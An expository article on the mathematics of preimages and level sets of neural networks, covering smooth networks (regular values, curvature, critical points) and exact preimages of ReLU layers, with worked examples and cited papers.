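# Preimages and level sets of neural networks: what the inputs that share an output reveal

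## What a preimage is

The preimage of an output value under a function is the set of all inputs that the function maps to that value. A trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. Every output therefore has a preimage, and studying these sets is one way to find out which differences between inputs affect the output.

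In symbols, the preimage of a value y under a function f is

f⁻¹(y) = {x : f(x) = y}.

For f(x) = x² on the real numbers, the preimage of 1 contains two points, −1 and 1. The preimage of 0 contains only 0, and the preimage of −1 is empty, since no real number has a negative square. A set D of values also has a preimage, f⁻¹(D), which consists of every x for which f(x) lies in D. For the same function, the preimage of the interval from 1 to 4 consists of two intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2.

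These examples come from PLP's *Images and preimages of sets*, a chapter section in an online textbook on mathematical proof. It warns that the symbol f⁻¹ also stands for the inverse function, which takes each output back to the one input that produced it. The function x² has no inverse on the real line, because an output of 1 could have come from −1 or 1, but it still has preimages. *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* remarks that a function can have preimages without having an inverse or even being injective. An injective function never maps two different inputs to the same output, and a surjective function has at least one preimage point for every value in the output space. The function x² has preimages although it is neither injective nor surjective.

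Every input belongs to the preimage of exactly one value, its own output. The preimages of single values therefore divide the whole input space into sets that do not overlap. The preimage of a set of values is the union of the preimages of those values.

### Networks as functions

A standard feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function, usually to each resulting number separately. Each of these numbers belongs to one unit, or neuron. Training adjusts the weights and biases, but a preimage is defined for a network whose weights and biases are fixed.

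The three activation functions that matter here are the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU. The sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh has the same S shape but runs from −1 to 1. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the final layer usually has only the linear step, and its outputs are the logits, the raw class scores before any conversion into probabilities. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest logit. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input changes slightly. For a network with one output, the Jacobian is a single row, the gradient.

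The activation pattern of an input to a ReLU network records which ReLU units are on (1) and which are off (0), with one digit per unit. As long as the pattern stays the same, each unit either passes its number along unchanged or contributes zero, so the network reduces to an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). A linear region is a set of inputs that share an activation pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example with two inputs x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and the output max(−y, min(0, −x)). Where x is positive and y is greater than x, the first two units of each hidden layer are on and the third is off. The pattern is therefore 110110 and the output is −x, so changing y within that region doesn't affect it.

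Researchers do not agree on what "linear region" means. Stargalla and colleagues collected six non-equivalent definitions from the literature, and their small example network has three to seven regions depending on the definition. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share an activation pattern an "activation region" and prove that every such region is convex. They use "linear region" for the possibly larger pieces formed when neighbouring activation regions compute the same affine function. They show that the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are very close for typical weights. From here on, "linear region" means the set of inputs that share one activation pattern.

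Some smooth networks are small enough that one can write their preimages down. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, give one that amounts to two units in a chain. Both units use softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation to ReLU. The first receives the inputs x₀ and x₁ with weights 2 and 1, the second receives the first unit's result with weight 4, and there are no biases. The output is

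N(x₀, x₁) = ln(1 + (1 + e^(2x₀ + x₁))⁴).

The inputs enter this formula only through the sum 2x₀ + x₁, and the output always rises with that sum. The preimage of any output value above ln 2 is therefore a straight line, 2x₀ + x₁ = k for some constant k, and the preimage of any value at or below ln 2 is empty. Adding 1 to x₀ and subtracting 2 from x₁ moves the input along such a line and leaves the output exactly where it was. (Larger smooth networks generally have curved preimages.)

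Preimages divide the input space into sets of inputs that share an output, and moving within one of these sets shows which changes to the input don't affect the output. In the two-unit network, this shows that the output depends only on one weighted sum. That would be just as true, but much harder to read off the weights, if a thousand units computed the same function. Preimages also have a practical use. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, start from engineering problems in which a network predicts how well a design will perform. The engineer wants every design that meets a target, in order to pick the cheapest or the least risky. Hess and Feuerriegel add a caution that applies to preimages generally: even an exact preimage is exact only for the learned predictor, and the true function behind the training data may have a different one.

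### Level sets, sublevel sets and components

For a function with one numerical output, the preimage of a single value is also called a level set. Contour lines on a map are level sets of elevation. A sublevel set contains the inputs whose output is at most a given value c, so it is the preimage of the range (−∞, c]. For x² and c = 4, the level set is the two points −2 and 2, and the sublevel set is the interval from −2 to 2. Sublevel sets are nested, since raising c can add inputs but never remove any. Hess and Feuerriegel work with sublevel sets throughout and call them simply "preimages", so readers need to keep the difference in mind when comparing their results with work on single output values.

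When a network has several outputs, a list of conditions replaces the single condition "at most c". In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025), the set of outputs is a polytope, a region defined by linear inequalities. One such list is that the cat logit is at least as high as each of the other logits. Its preimage is the set of all inputs that the classifier labels as cats, plus any others where cat ties for the highest logit.

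A preimage may consist of separate pieces, called components. Two points are in the same component exactly when a path inside the preimage joins them. The level set of x² at 1 has two components, the points −1 and 1, because any path between them passes through inputs whose squares are less than 1.

Benfenati and Marta show the same thing in two dimensions with the Ackley function, a common test problem for optimisation methods:

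a(x, y) = −20 exp(−0.2 √(0.5(x² + y²))) − exp(0.5(cos 2πx + cos 2πy)) + e + 20.

Its graph is a broad funnel with a regular pattern of dips in its sides. On their contour plot, four separate red curves belong to the same level set. The output is the same at every point on all four, but any path from one curve to another passes through points where the output is higher or lower. Changing the sign of x or y leaves a(x, y) unchanged, so if a loop in a level set touches neither axis, its three mirror images are in the same level set.

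Benfenati and Marta count two inputs as equivalent only if they can be joined by a curve along which the output never changes. Their "equivalence class" is therefore one component of a preimage, and a preimage may contain many such classes. The abstract of their companion paper, *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), instead defines the class as all the points with the same output, which would put the four red curves in one class. The difference matters because a method that follows one component, however accurately, gives no information about whether there are others.

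### What a preimage is not

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest logit. Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, write the boundary of class j as the set where

f_j − max_{i≠j} f_i = 0,

with f_i the logit of class i. So the boundary of a class is a level set, but a level set of one particular function at one particular value. The maximum in the formula is necessary. If one subtracts just two logits, the zero level set also contains inputs where those two classes tie for second place behind a third, and the decision boundary between them is only part of that set. Other values have level sets of their own. The inputs on which "cat" leads its nearest rival by exactly 3 form one, and it lies entirely among the inputs that the classifier labels as cats.

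Researchers often use optimisation to find an input that produces a chosen output, which gives them one point of the preimage. To find points on the zero level set, Atzmon and colleagues scatter starting points over the input space and move each one by a version of Newton's method. They use the Jacobian to make a linear approximation of the network at the current point, take the shortest step that would bring the approximation to zero, and repeat this 10 to 20 times. They report that the method usually reaches a zero of the network, though this is not guaranteed and the zero can be far from the starting point. These points are enough for their purpose, which is to shift the level set during training, but they would not show how the points connect or whether the level set has a component that no starting point reached.

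An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that alters the classifier's answer. Benfenati and Marta mention a picture of a king penguin that a classifier labels a chihuahua after a little noise is added. The original and altered pictures are close together but lie in different preimages, whereas two points in the same preimage can be as far apart as the input space allows. Some of the same methods apply to studying preimages and finding adversarial examples, because an adversarial change has to move the input across a decision boundary. Atzmon and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had used the one-output version of their Newton step to find adversarial perturbations.

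Discussions of training also use level sets, but usually in the space of weights rather than inputs. The loss measures a network's errors on its training data. If the data stay fixed and the weights vary, the loss is a function of the weights, and its level sets contain weight settings with equal loss. These sets don't show which inputs share an output. Benfenati and Marta also apply their geometry to weights. For one fixed input (x₀, x₁), they change the weights a and b and the bias d of a single unit, and the output stays constant as long as ax₀ + bx₁ + d does. A much stricter condition is that two weight settings give the same output on every input. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all such settings a "fiber", which may confuse newcomers because mathematicians also use that word for the preimage of a point.

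The curved shapes that interpretability researchers find inside networks are images, not preimages. The image of a set of inputs is the set of outputs that the function produces from them. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model trained to predict the next frame of a simulated car in a valley, and plots the vector of activations that the model's encoder produces from a picture of the car at each position. The vectors lie along a string-like curve, with neighbouring positions of the car at neighbouring points. This curve is the image of those pictures. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the function maps into it, so the preimage of an image can contain more than the original inputs. The function x² maps the interval from 1 to 2 onto the interval from 1 to 4, but the preimage of the interval from 1 to 4 also contains everything from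 −2 to −1. In the same way, the encoder might map pictures that show no car at all to points on Goodfire's curve. Checking this would require finding the preimage of the curve or, since exact matches are rare in practice, the inputs whose activations are within some small distance ε of it.

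## Why small smooth networks have curved preimages

The softplus network above has straight preimages because its output depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. But most smooth networks, even very small ones, have curved preimages. A network is smooth if its activation functions have derivatives of every order, as sigmoid, tanh and softplus do. ReLU has a corner at zero, so the preimages of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces. For a smooth network, the numbers of inputs and outputs usually determine the dimension of a preimage, and the hidden units determine whether it is curved.

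### Counting dimensions

A function of two inputs can show where the dimension comes from. Harvard's lecture notes *Differential Geometry* use f(x, y) = x³y² − xy³, which equals −4 at the point (1, 2). The gradient there is (4, −8), so a small step (a, b) changes the output by about 4a − 8b. This is zero when a = 2b, so (2, 1) is a null direction, meaning that a small step along it leaves the output unchanged to first order.

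The implicit function theorem shows that the output stays at exactly −4 along some path through (1, 2), not just to first order. If the partial derivative f_y is not zero at a point, the level set near that point is the graph of a function y = g(x), with slope −f_x/f_y. Near (1, 2), f_y is close to −8, so for any fixed x near 1 the output falls as y rises. It starts above −4 and ends below it, so it equals −4 at exactly one y, which is g(x). The slope at (1, 2) is −4/(−8) = 1/2, which agrees with the null direction. If f_y is zero but f_x is not, the same argument gives x as a function of y. The argument fails only where both derivatives are zero.

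The regular value theorem extends this to more inputs and outputs. Let f be a smooth map from n inputs to m outputs, with n at least m, and let y be an output value. If the Jacobian has rank m at every point of f⁻¹(y), then f⁻¹(y) is empty or a manifold of dimension n − m. Rank m means no output's gradient is a linear combination of the other outputs' gradients. A manifold is a set that looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space up close, though it may curve as a whole. A manifold of dimension zero is a set of isolated points.

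Milnor (1965), in *Topology from the Differentiable Viewpoint*, proves the theorem by adding outputs to the map. At a point of the preimage, a null direction satisfies m independent linear equations in n unknowns, so the null directions form a flat space of dimension n − m. Milnor appends n − m linear functions of the input to the original outputs, chosen so that moving in any null direction changes at least one of them. The enlarged map has as many outputs as inputs and an invertible Jacobian, so by the inverse function theorem it is one-to-one near the point and has a smooth inverse. Near the point, the preimage is the set where the first m outputs equal y and the other n − m vary freely, so those n − m outputs serve as coordinates on it. Milnor also shows that the null directions at a point are exactly the directions tangent to the preimage there.

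Fixing the value of each output imposes one condition on the input, and each independent condition removes one dimension. A network with two inputs and one output has curves as preimages, and one with three inputs and one output has surfaces. With three inputs and two outputs, the preimages are curves again, because fixing each output gives a surface and the two surfaces meet along a curve. A classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset takes 784 pixels and returns 10 logits, so the set of inputs that share all 10 logits normally has dimension 774.

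The count changes if the outputs are probabilities. Softmax turns m logits z_j into m probabilities by dividing each e^(z_j) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The probabilities add up to 1, so any m − 1 of them determine the last. Benfenati and Marta therefore count a softmax over m classes as m − 1 outputs. The rows of the Jacobian of all m probabilities add up to zero, so it never has rank m, and the theorem applies only after one probability is left out. For the digit classifier, this gives preimages of dimension 775, one more than with logits. The extra dimension arises because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

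A narrow hidden layer can have a similar effect. If a network has three inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs, its Jacobian has rank at most 1. Its preimages are then planes rather than the curves expected from the number of inputs and outputs alone.

### One hidden unit gives straight lines, two can bend them

Any network whose first hidden layer has only one unit behaves like the softplus network, since its output depends only on the weighted sum w·x + b. With two inputs, every level set consists of parallel straight lines, and adding layers after that unit can't change this.

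With a second unit in the same layer, the lines can bend. Take

f(x₁, x₂) = tanh x₁ + tanh x₂.

This is a network with one hidden unit that receives x₁, another that receives x₂, and an output unit that adds their results. All nonzero weights are 1, and there are no biases.

In the hidden space, whose coordinates are h₁ = tanh x₁ and h₂ = tanh x₂, the condition f = 1 becomes the straight line h₁ + h₂ = 1. Both coordinates lie strictly between −1 and 1, so the possible pairs fill a square without its edges. The part of the line inside this square is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), without its end points.

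To return to input space, one undoes tanh with its inverse, artanh h = ½ ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)). The segment becomes

x₂ = artanh(1 − tanh x₁), for x₁ above 0.

The table follows the segment from its midpoint towards one end. Swapping the coordinates gives the points on the other half.

| Hidden point (h₁, h₂) | Input point (x₁, x₂) | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.549, 0.549) | −1 |
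| (0.8, 0.2) | (1.099, 0.203) | −0.375 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (1.472, 0.100) | −0.192 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (2.647, 0.010) | −0.020 |

The bend comes from uneven stretching. Near h = 0, artanh hardly changes distances, but near h = 1 it stretches them without limit. The step from h₁ = 0.9 to h₁ = 0.99 moves x₁ by more than 1, while the matching step from h₂ = 0.1 to h₂ = 0.01 moves x₂ by only 0.09. A finite segment in hidden space becomes an infinitely long curve in input space. The curve approaches the positive parts of both axes but never touches them, because f = 1 can be rewritten as (e^(2x₁) − 1)(e^(2x₂) − 1) = 4, and on an axis one factor would be zero.

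The level set f = 0 is a straight line, because tanh x₁ = −tanh x₂ exactly when x₂ = −x₁. The set f = 2 is empty, because both terms are less than 1. Every value strictly between −2 and 2 gives one unbroken curve, which is straight only for 0. The gradient is (1 − h₁², 1 − h₂²), and neither entry is ever zero, so the regular value theorem applies to every output value of this network. The theorem shows that each level set is either a curve or empty, but not whether the curve bends.

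### Measuring the bend

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there. A straight line has curvature 0. For a level curve one can find it by differentiating twice. Let γ(s) be a point that moves along the curve at unit speed, so that f(γ(s)) = c for every s. Differentiating once gives

∇f · t = 0,

where t is the unit tangent, the velocity of the moving point. Differentiating again gives

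tᵀHt + ∇f · γ″ = 0,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. At unit speed the acceleration γ″ is perpendicular to t, so it points along the gradient or against it, and its length is the curvature. Therefore

curvature = |tᵀHt| / |∇f|.

At the symmetric point of the curve f = 1, both hidden values are 0.5. The second derivative of tanh is −2h(1 − h²), which is −0.75 there, so both diagonal entries of H are −0.75 and the other entries are zero. With t = (1, −1)/√2, this gives tᵀHt = −0.75. The gradient is (0.75, 0.75), with length about 1.061, so the curvature is 0.75/1.061, or about 0.707, and the fitting circle has a radius of about 1.41. The curve straightens as it nears the axes, with curvature falling to about 0.54 at (1.099, 0.203) and about 0.33 at (1.472, 0.100).

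For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), the numerator splits into one term per hidden unit:

tᵀHt = Σ vᵢ σ″(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)(wᵢ·t)².

This explains each of the cases above. With a single unit, the tangent is perpendicular to w₁, so the only term is zero and the level sets are straight, even though the output can be a strongly curved function of the input. On the line f = 0 of the tanh example, the two units' terms have equal size and opposite sign, so they cancel. On the curve f = 1, both terms are negative, so their sum is nonzero.

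Larger weights make the bends sharper. The level curve tanh 5x₁ + tanh 5x₂ = 1 is the curve tanh x₁ + tanh x₂ = 1 shrunk to a fifth of its size, so its curvature at the point where x₁ = x₂ is five times as large, about 3.5. As the weights keep growing, the curve approaches the positive halves of the two axes, which meet at a right angle.

### Two outputs need a third hidden unit

A preimage's dimension doesn't determine whether it is curved. Benfenati and Marta's example network has three inputs, two sigmoid hidden units and two sigmoid outputs, and its weight matrices have full rank. Its preimages therefore have dimension 3 − 2 = 1. Benfenati and Marta write that the null direction generally depends on the point, so that the preimages are "not straight lines but curves". In this network, however, the null direction is the same everywhere, so the preimages are straight lines.

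The second layer multiplies the two hidden values by an invertible 2 × 2 matrix, adds biases and applies the sigmoid to each result. Each of these steps is reversible, so two inputs can share an output only if they share both hidden values, and therefore both weighted sums in the first layer. In three dimensions, the points where two independent weighted sums have given values form a straight line. The preimages are therefore all parallel lines.

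A third hidden unit removes the restriction. Consider the network with outputs

(tanh x₁ + tanh x₂, tanh x₂ + tanh x₃).

For the output (1, 1), x₁ and x₃ both equal artanh(1 − tanh x₂), so plotting either one against x₂ gives the curve from the earlier example. The preimage is a single bent curve in three dimensions. The preimage of (0, 0) is still a straight line, x₁ = x₃ = −x₂. In general, if a network has one hidden layer, full-rank weights and a one-to-one activation function such as the sigmoid or tanh, its preimages can bend only if it has more hidden units than outputs. A bent preimage therefore requires at least two hidden units when there is one output, and at least three when there are two.

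### Why plots show segments

The curve f = 1 is infinitely long, so no plot shows all of it. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the plot shows only the part from (0.243, 1) to (1, 0.243). If they range from −0.5 to 0.5, it shows none of the curve, because the largest possible output is about 0.92. A short enough piece also looks straight. A stretch of length 0.2 around the point where the two inputs are equal departs from a straight line by less than 0.004.

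Milnor gives a version of the regular value theorem for regions with a boundary. If a value is regular both for the function and for its restriction to the boundary, the preimage can end only on the boundary. He adds that a one-dimensional manifold in a closed and bounded region consists of finitely many loops and segments. So each piece of a regular value's level curve is either a loop or a segment with both ends on the edge of the allowed range. (Milnor assumes a smooth boundary, but the result also holds for a square if the curve avoids the corners.) If a plotted curve stops inside the allowed range, either the value isn't regular or the computation went wrong.

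Benfenati and Marta found both kinds in networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of five sigmoid units each, and one output. They trained one network on the square from −1 to 1 to approximate e^(x² + y² − 2), whose level sets are circles. The network's level set through (0.25, 0.25) was a closed curve close to a circle. Whether a network can have closed level curves depends on its width. They trained another network on points with both coordinates between 0 and 1 to approximate e^(x² + y − 2), whose level sets are parabolas. The target's level set through (0.25, 0.25) is y = 0.3125 − x², which crosses the training square from (0, 0.3125) to about (0.559, 0).

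The second network's level curve followed the parabola closely inside the square but soon diverged from it outside the square, where there were no training points. The outer part still belongs to the network's preimage, since the output there is the same, but it carries no information about the function that the network was supposed to learn. In other cases the outer part consists of inputs that can't occur. Benfenati and Marta mention pixel brightness, which runs from 0 to 255. A level set may continue to a brightness of 257, which no image can have.

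### Critical values

The regular value theorem requires the Jacobian to have full rank at every point of the preimage. An input where its rank is less than m is a critical point, and the output there is a critical value. All other values are regular. In lecture notes from the University of Toronto, this includes values that no input produces, so 2 is a regular value of tanh x₁ + tanh x₂ even though its preimage is empty. For a network with one output, the critical points are the inputs where the gradient is zero, such as peaks, low points and saddles of the output.

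At a critical value, the preimage may not be a manifold, or it may have the wrong dimension. For example, the level sets of x² + y² are circles for positive values and empty for negative values. The gradient, (2x, 2y), is zero only at the origin, so 0 is the only critical value, and its level set is a single point instead of a curve.

Similarly, every closed level curve of a smooth network with two inputs surrounds a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The output is constant along the curve, so it is either constant inside as well or has a maximum or minimum at some point inside, and the gradient is zero there in both cases. The nearly circular level curve in the first of the two trained networks must therefore surround a critical point.

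This conflicts with the theory the experiment was meant to illustrate. In *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, Benfenati and Marta (2022) assume that all weight matrices have full rank and conclude that every output value is regular. They argue that the whole network has a full-rank Jacobian because each layer does. That holds if the layers only get narrower, but it can fail once a layer gets wider. The first layer of the trained network maps two inputs to five hidden values, so it turns the input plane into a curved sheet in a five-dimensional space. Even if the output has a nonzero gradient everywhere in that space, the gradient can be perpendicular to the sheet at some point. Moving along the sheet from that point doesn't change the output to first order, so the network has a critical point there.

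Three hidden units are enough for an exact counterexample:

g(x₁, x₂) = tanh x₁ + tanh x₂ − tanh(x₁ + x₂).

Both weight matrices have full rank. By the addition formula for tanh, g equals the product tanh x₁ · tanh x₂ · tanh(x₁ + x₂), so its zero level set consists of the three lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0. These lines cross at the origin, where the gradient is zero. The level set doesn't resemble a single line near the crossing at any scale, so it isn't a manifold. The lines divide the plane into six sectors in which g is alternately positive and negative. The set g = 0.01 has one curve in each positive sector, and g = −0.01 has one in each negative sector. As the value passes through 0, the three curves meet at the origin and then separate into the other three sectors.

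### Why critical values are rare, and when they matter

Sard's theorem (1942) states that the critical values of a smooth map have measure zero. For a single output, this means that intervals of arbitrarily small total length can cover all the critical values, so a value picked at random from an interval is critical with probability zero.

For a function of one input, the proof is short. Divide an input range of length 1 into N equal pieces, and let K be the largest size of the second derivative. On a piece that contains a critical point, the first derivative can't exceed K/N in size, so the output varies by at most K/N². There are at most N such pieces, so their outputs cover a total length of at most K/N, which goes to zero as N grows. With two inputs there are N² pieces, and the same estimate gives only K, which doesn't shrink, so the general proof also has to use higher derivatives. Milnor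 notes that the proof requires the function to have many derivatives. Networks built from sigmoid, tanh or softplus units meet this requirement because they have derivatives of every order.

The theorem limits the number of critical values, not critical points. If a function is constant, every input is a critical point, but there is only one critical value.

Researchers also don't choose output values at random. Zero is the usual threshold for a classifier with one logit, and if g were such a classifier, its decision boundary would be the three crossing lines. Searching for the input that gives a unit its highest output means searching for the preimage of a critical value, as long as that input lies in the interior of the allowed range. In a bounded region, the number of components of a level set can change only at a critical value of the function or of its restriction to the boundary. Without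 bounds, a component can also disappear by moving off to infinity. The tanh network with two hidden units has no critical values, yet its level curves disappear as the output value reaches 2. The symmetric point of the curve lies at x₁ = x₂ = 1.83 for the value 1.9 and at 2.99 for the value 1.99, and it keeps moving outwards as the value approaches 2.

A small change to the network can remove an exact crossing at the threshold. For example, adding a bias of 0.01 to the output of g breaks the boundary into three separate curves. But the curves near a critical value still turn sharply, because the gradient in the denominator of the curvature formula is close to zero there. Where the curves come closest to the origin, their curvature is about 6 on the level set g = 0.001 and about 60 on g = 0.000001. A numerical method that follows such a curve has to take very short steps around the turn, or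 it may land on a different component.

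## Preimages of ReLU networks

A ReLU unit switches between on and off where its weighted sum plus bias is zero. These inputs form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line in the plane. The preimages of ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, so one can compute them exactly with linear algebra. They can also be much larger than those of smooth networks, because a ReLU unit outputs zero over the half of the input space where it is off.

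### The preimage of one layer

Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues (2017), in *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities*, gave a procedure for computing the complete preimage of a fully connected ReLU layer from its weights. Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, sets out the derivation. Let the layer be y = ReLU(Wx + b), where wᵢ is row i of W, and suppose y is known. If yᵢ is positive, x lies on the hyperplane wᵢ·x + bᵢ = yᵢ. If yᵢ is zero, x lies in the half-space wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0. The preimage is the intersection of these hyperplanes and half-spaces. If any entry of y is negative, the preimage is empty.

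Take a layer with two inputs and two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

| Output (h₁, h₂) | Conditions on the input | Preimage |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | x₁ + x₂ = 3, x₁ − x₂ = 1 | The point (2, 1) |
| (2, 0) | x₁ + x₂ = 3, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | A ray from (1.5, 1.5), up and to the left |
| (0, 1) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ = 1 | A ray from (1, 0), down and to the left |
| (0, 0) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | A quarter of the plane, with its corner at (0.5, 0.5) |

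Carlsson also requires every coordinate of x to be at least zero, because the input to a hidden layer is usually the output of an earlier ReLU layer. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* uses the same restriction for the same reason. With this restriction, the ray for (2, 0) becomes a segment that ends at (0, 3), and the quarter-plane shrinks to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

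### The dual basis

When a layer has as many units as inputs, Carlsson replaces the list of conditions with an explicit formula. With d units, the d − 1 hyperplanes of the units other than i meet along a line. Let eᵢ be a vector along this line that points towards the side where unit i is off. Moving along eᵢ lowers the weighted sum of unit i and doesn't change any other unit's sum. The vectors e₁, …, e_d form the dual basis.

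Now let x* be the input for which Wx* + b equals y exactly. There, the units with positive outputs have the right values, and those with zero outputs are exactly at their thresholds. Any input can be written in just one way as x* plus a combination of the dual basis vectors. If yⱼ is positive, the coefficient of eⱼ has to be zero, since any movement along eⱼ would change yⱼ. If yᵢ is zero, the coefficient of eᵢ can be any number that isn't negative. So the preimage is

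P(y) = {x* + Σ αᵢeᵢ : αᵢ ≥ 0},

where the sum runs over the units with zero output. This set is a cone with its tip at x*. In the example, e₁ = (−1, −1) and e₂ = (−1, 1). For the output (2, 0), x* is (1.5, 1.5) and the formula gives the ray (1.5 − α, 1.5 + α).

Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) formalize this construction in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*. Their dual vectors are the columns of W⁻¹, which point in the opposite direction to Carlsson's. Vallin et al. show that the dimension of the preimage equals the number of zeros in the output, as in the table above.

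The formula requires the hyperplanes to be in general position. Carlsson takes this to mean that no two are parallel, which is enough in the plane but not in three dimensions. For example, no two of the planes x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0 are parallel, but all three contain the x₃ axis. No change to the input can then alter one unit's sum while keeping the other two fixed. Vallin and colleagues require the rows of W to be linearly independent, which rules out such cases.

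The formula also extends to layers with fewer units than inputs. The input can then move any distance in either direction along any vector perpendicular to all the rows of the weight matrix without changing the output. For an image of 784 pixels and a layer of 100 units, 30 of which are off, the preimage has dimension 684 + 30 = 714.

A layer with more units than inputs has no dual basis, because its rows can't be linearly independent. The hyperplanes and half-spaces still define the preimage, which can be a single point even when many units are off. According to *Optimal lower Lipschitz bounds for ReLU layers, saturation, and phase retrieval* (2025), a layer is injective if and only if the rows of its active units span the input space at every input, counting units exactly at their thresholds as active. A layer with as many units as inputs can't meet this condition on the whole input space,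 because turning off one unit leaves too few rows. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) studies how wide a layer with random weights must be to meet it, and notes that a designed layer needs only two units per input. Such a layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first gives x.

Vallin and colleagues describe a layer with a dual basis as a projection followed by an invertible affine map. The projection moves every input onto the cone of inputs where no unit's sum is negative. The layer's d hyperplanes cut the input space into 2^d sectors, and all but one lose at least one dimension in the projection. With ten units, only one sector in 1,024 keeps its full dimension. If inputs from two classes land on the same point of the cone, no later layer can separate them. For the same reason, *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) points out that a deep ReLU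 network can be injective only if its first k layers form an injective network for every k.

### Working backwards through the layers

To find a preimage under several layers, one starts at the output and works back. The preimage under the last layer is a set of flat pieces in the space of the previous layer's outputs. Each piece then becomes a target for the previous layer. One splits it by which coordinates are zero, that is, by activation pattern, and finds the preimage of each part separately. The positive coordinates determine a point x*, and each zero coordinate adds a direction eᵢ. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, recall an old result that if the target is a union of sets defined by linear inequalities, so is its preimage.

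Suppose a second layer follows the two units h₁ and h₂ above, and the network's output is

g = ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(h₁ − 1) − ReLU(1 − h₁).

Since h₂ is never negative, this equals h₂ − |h₁ − 1|. In the plane of h₁ and h₂, the preimage of 0 is a V with its tip at (1, 0). The right arm goes on forever, and the left arm stops at (0, 1) because h₁ can't be negative. The preimage of this V under the first layer has four pieces.

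| Part of the V | First-layer units on | Piece of the preimage in the input plane |
|---|---|---|
| Right arm | Both | A ray from (1, 1) to the right |
| Left arm | Both | The segment from (1, 1) to (1, 0) |
| Tip, (1, 0) | h₁ only | A ray from (1, 1), up and to the left |
| End of the left arm, (0, 1) | h₂ only | A ray from (1, 0), down and to the left |

The pattern with both units off contributes nothing, because the V doesn't pass through (0, 0). Three of the pieces meet at (1, 1), so the preimage forks there. Carlsson and his co-authors describe preimages in general as piecewise linear manifolds "with possibly multiple branches". Under the definition used so far, this preimage isn't a manifold at the fork.

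A small change in the output value removes the fork. For g = 0.1, the V lifts off the h₁ axis, so its tip no longer has a zero coordinate and the ray up and to the left disappears, leaving a single bent line. For g = −0.1, the axis cuts off the tip of the V, and the preimage is two separate bent lines.

Forks like this are rare, as critical values are for smooth networks. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) proves that for a ReLU network with one output, all but finitely many output values are "transversal". The preimage of a transversal value is either empty or made of flat pieces with one dimension fewer than the input space. Having only finitely many exceptions is a stronger guarantee than Sard's theorem, which allows infinitely many critical values. The exceptions are the values the network takes on cells where it is constant, where a cell is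 a linear region or any of its faces, edges or corners. In the example, g is constant along the ray up and to the left, which is the edge between two linear regions. *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) translates these divisions of the input space into toric geometry, a branch of algebraic geometry.

In three dimensions, Carlsson starts from a triangle, the part of a plane that lies in the region where all three outputs are positive or zero. The triangle's preimage under one layer has seven flat pieces, one from its interior, one from each edge and one from each corner. For a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of d units and a decision boundary at zero, Vallin and colleagues give the general count as 2^d − 2^m, where m is the number of output weights with the same sign as the output bias. They exclude special cases such as a zero weight or bias in the output. Carlsson's triangle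 corresponds to d = 3 and m = 0, which gives 8 − 1 = 7. In a deeper network, each piece can cross the hyperplanes of earlier layers and split again, so the number of pieces can grow very quickly. But the pieces aren't independent, because all the new ones from one layer extend along the same d dual vectors.

### A hexagon that can pass for a circle

A network with two inputs and three hidden units shows how flat pieces can form a closed curve. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be three vectors of length 1 in the plane, 120° apart, and let

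f(x) = ReLU(u₁·x) + ReLU(u₂·x) + ReLU(u₃·x).

Each unit switches on or off along a line through the origin, and the three lines divide the plane into six sectors of 60°. In three of the sectors only one unit is on, so f(x) = uₖ·x for that unit. In the other three, two units are on. The three vectors add up to zero, so the sum of any two is minus the third, which also has length 1. So in every sector the preimage of 1 is a segment of a line at distance 1 from the origin. The six segments form a regular hexagon with its corners at distance 2/√3, or about 1.155, from the origin.

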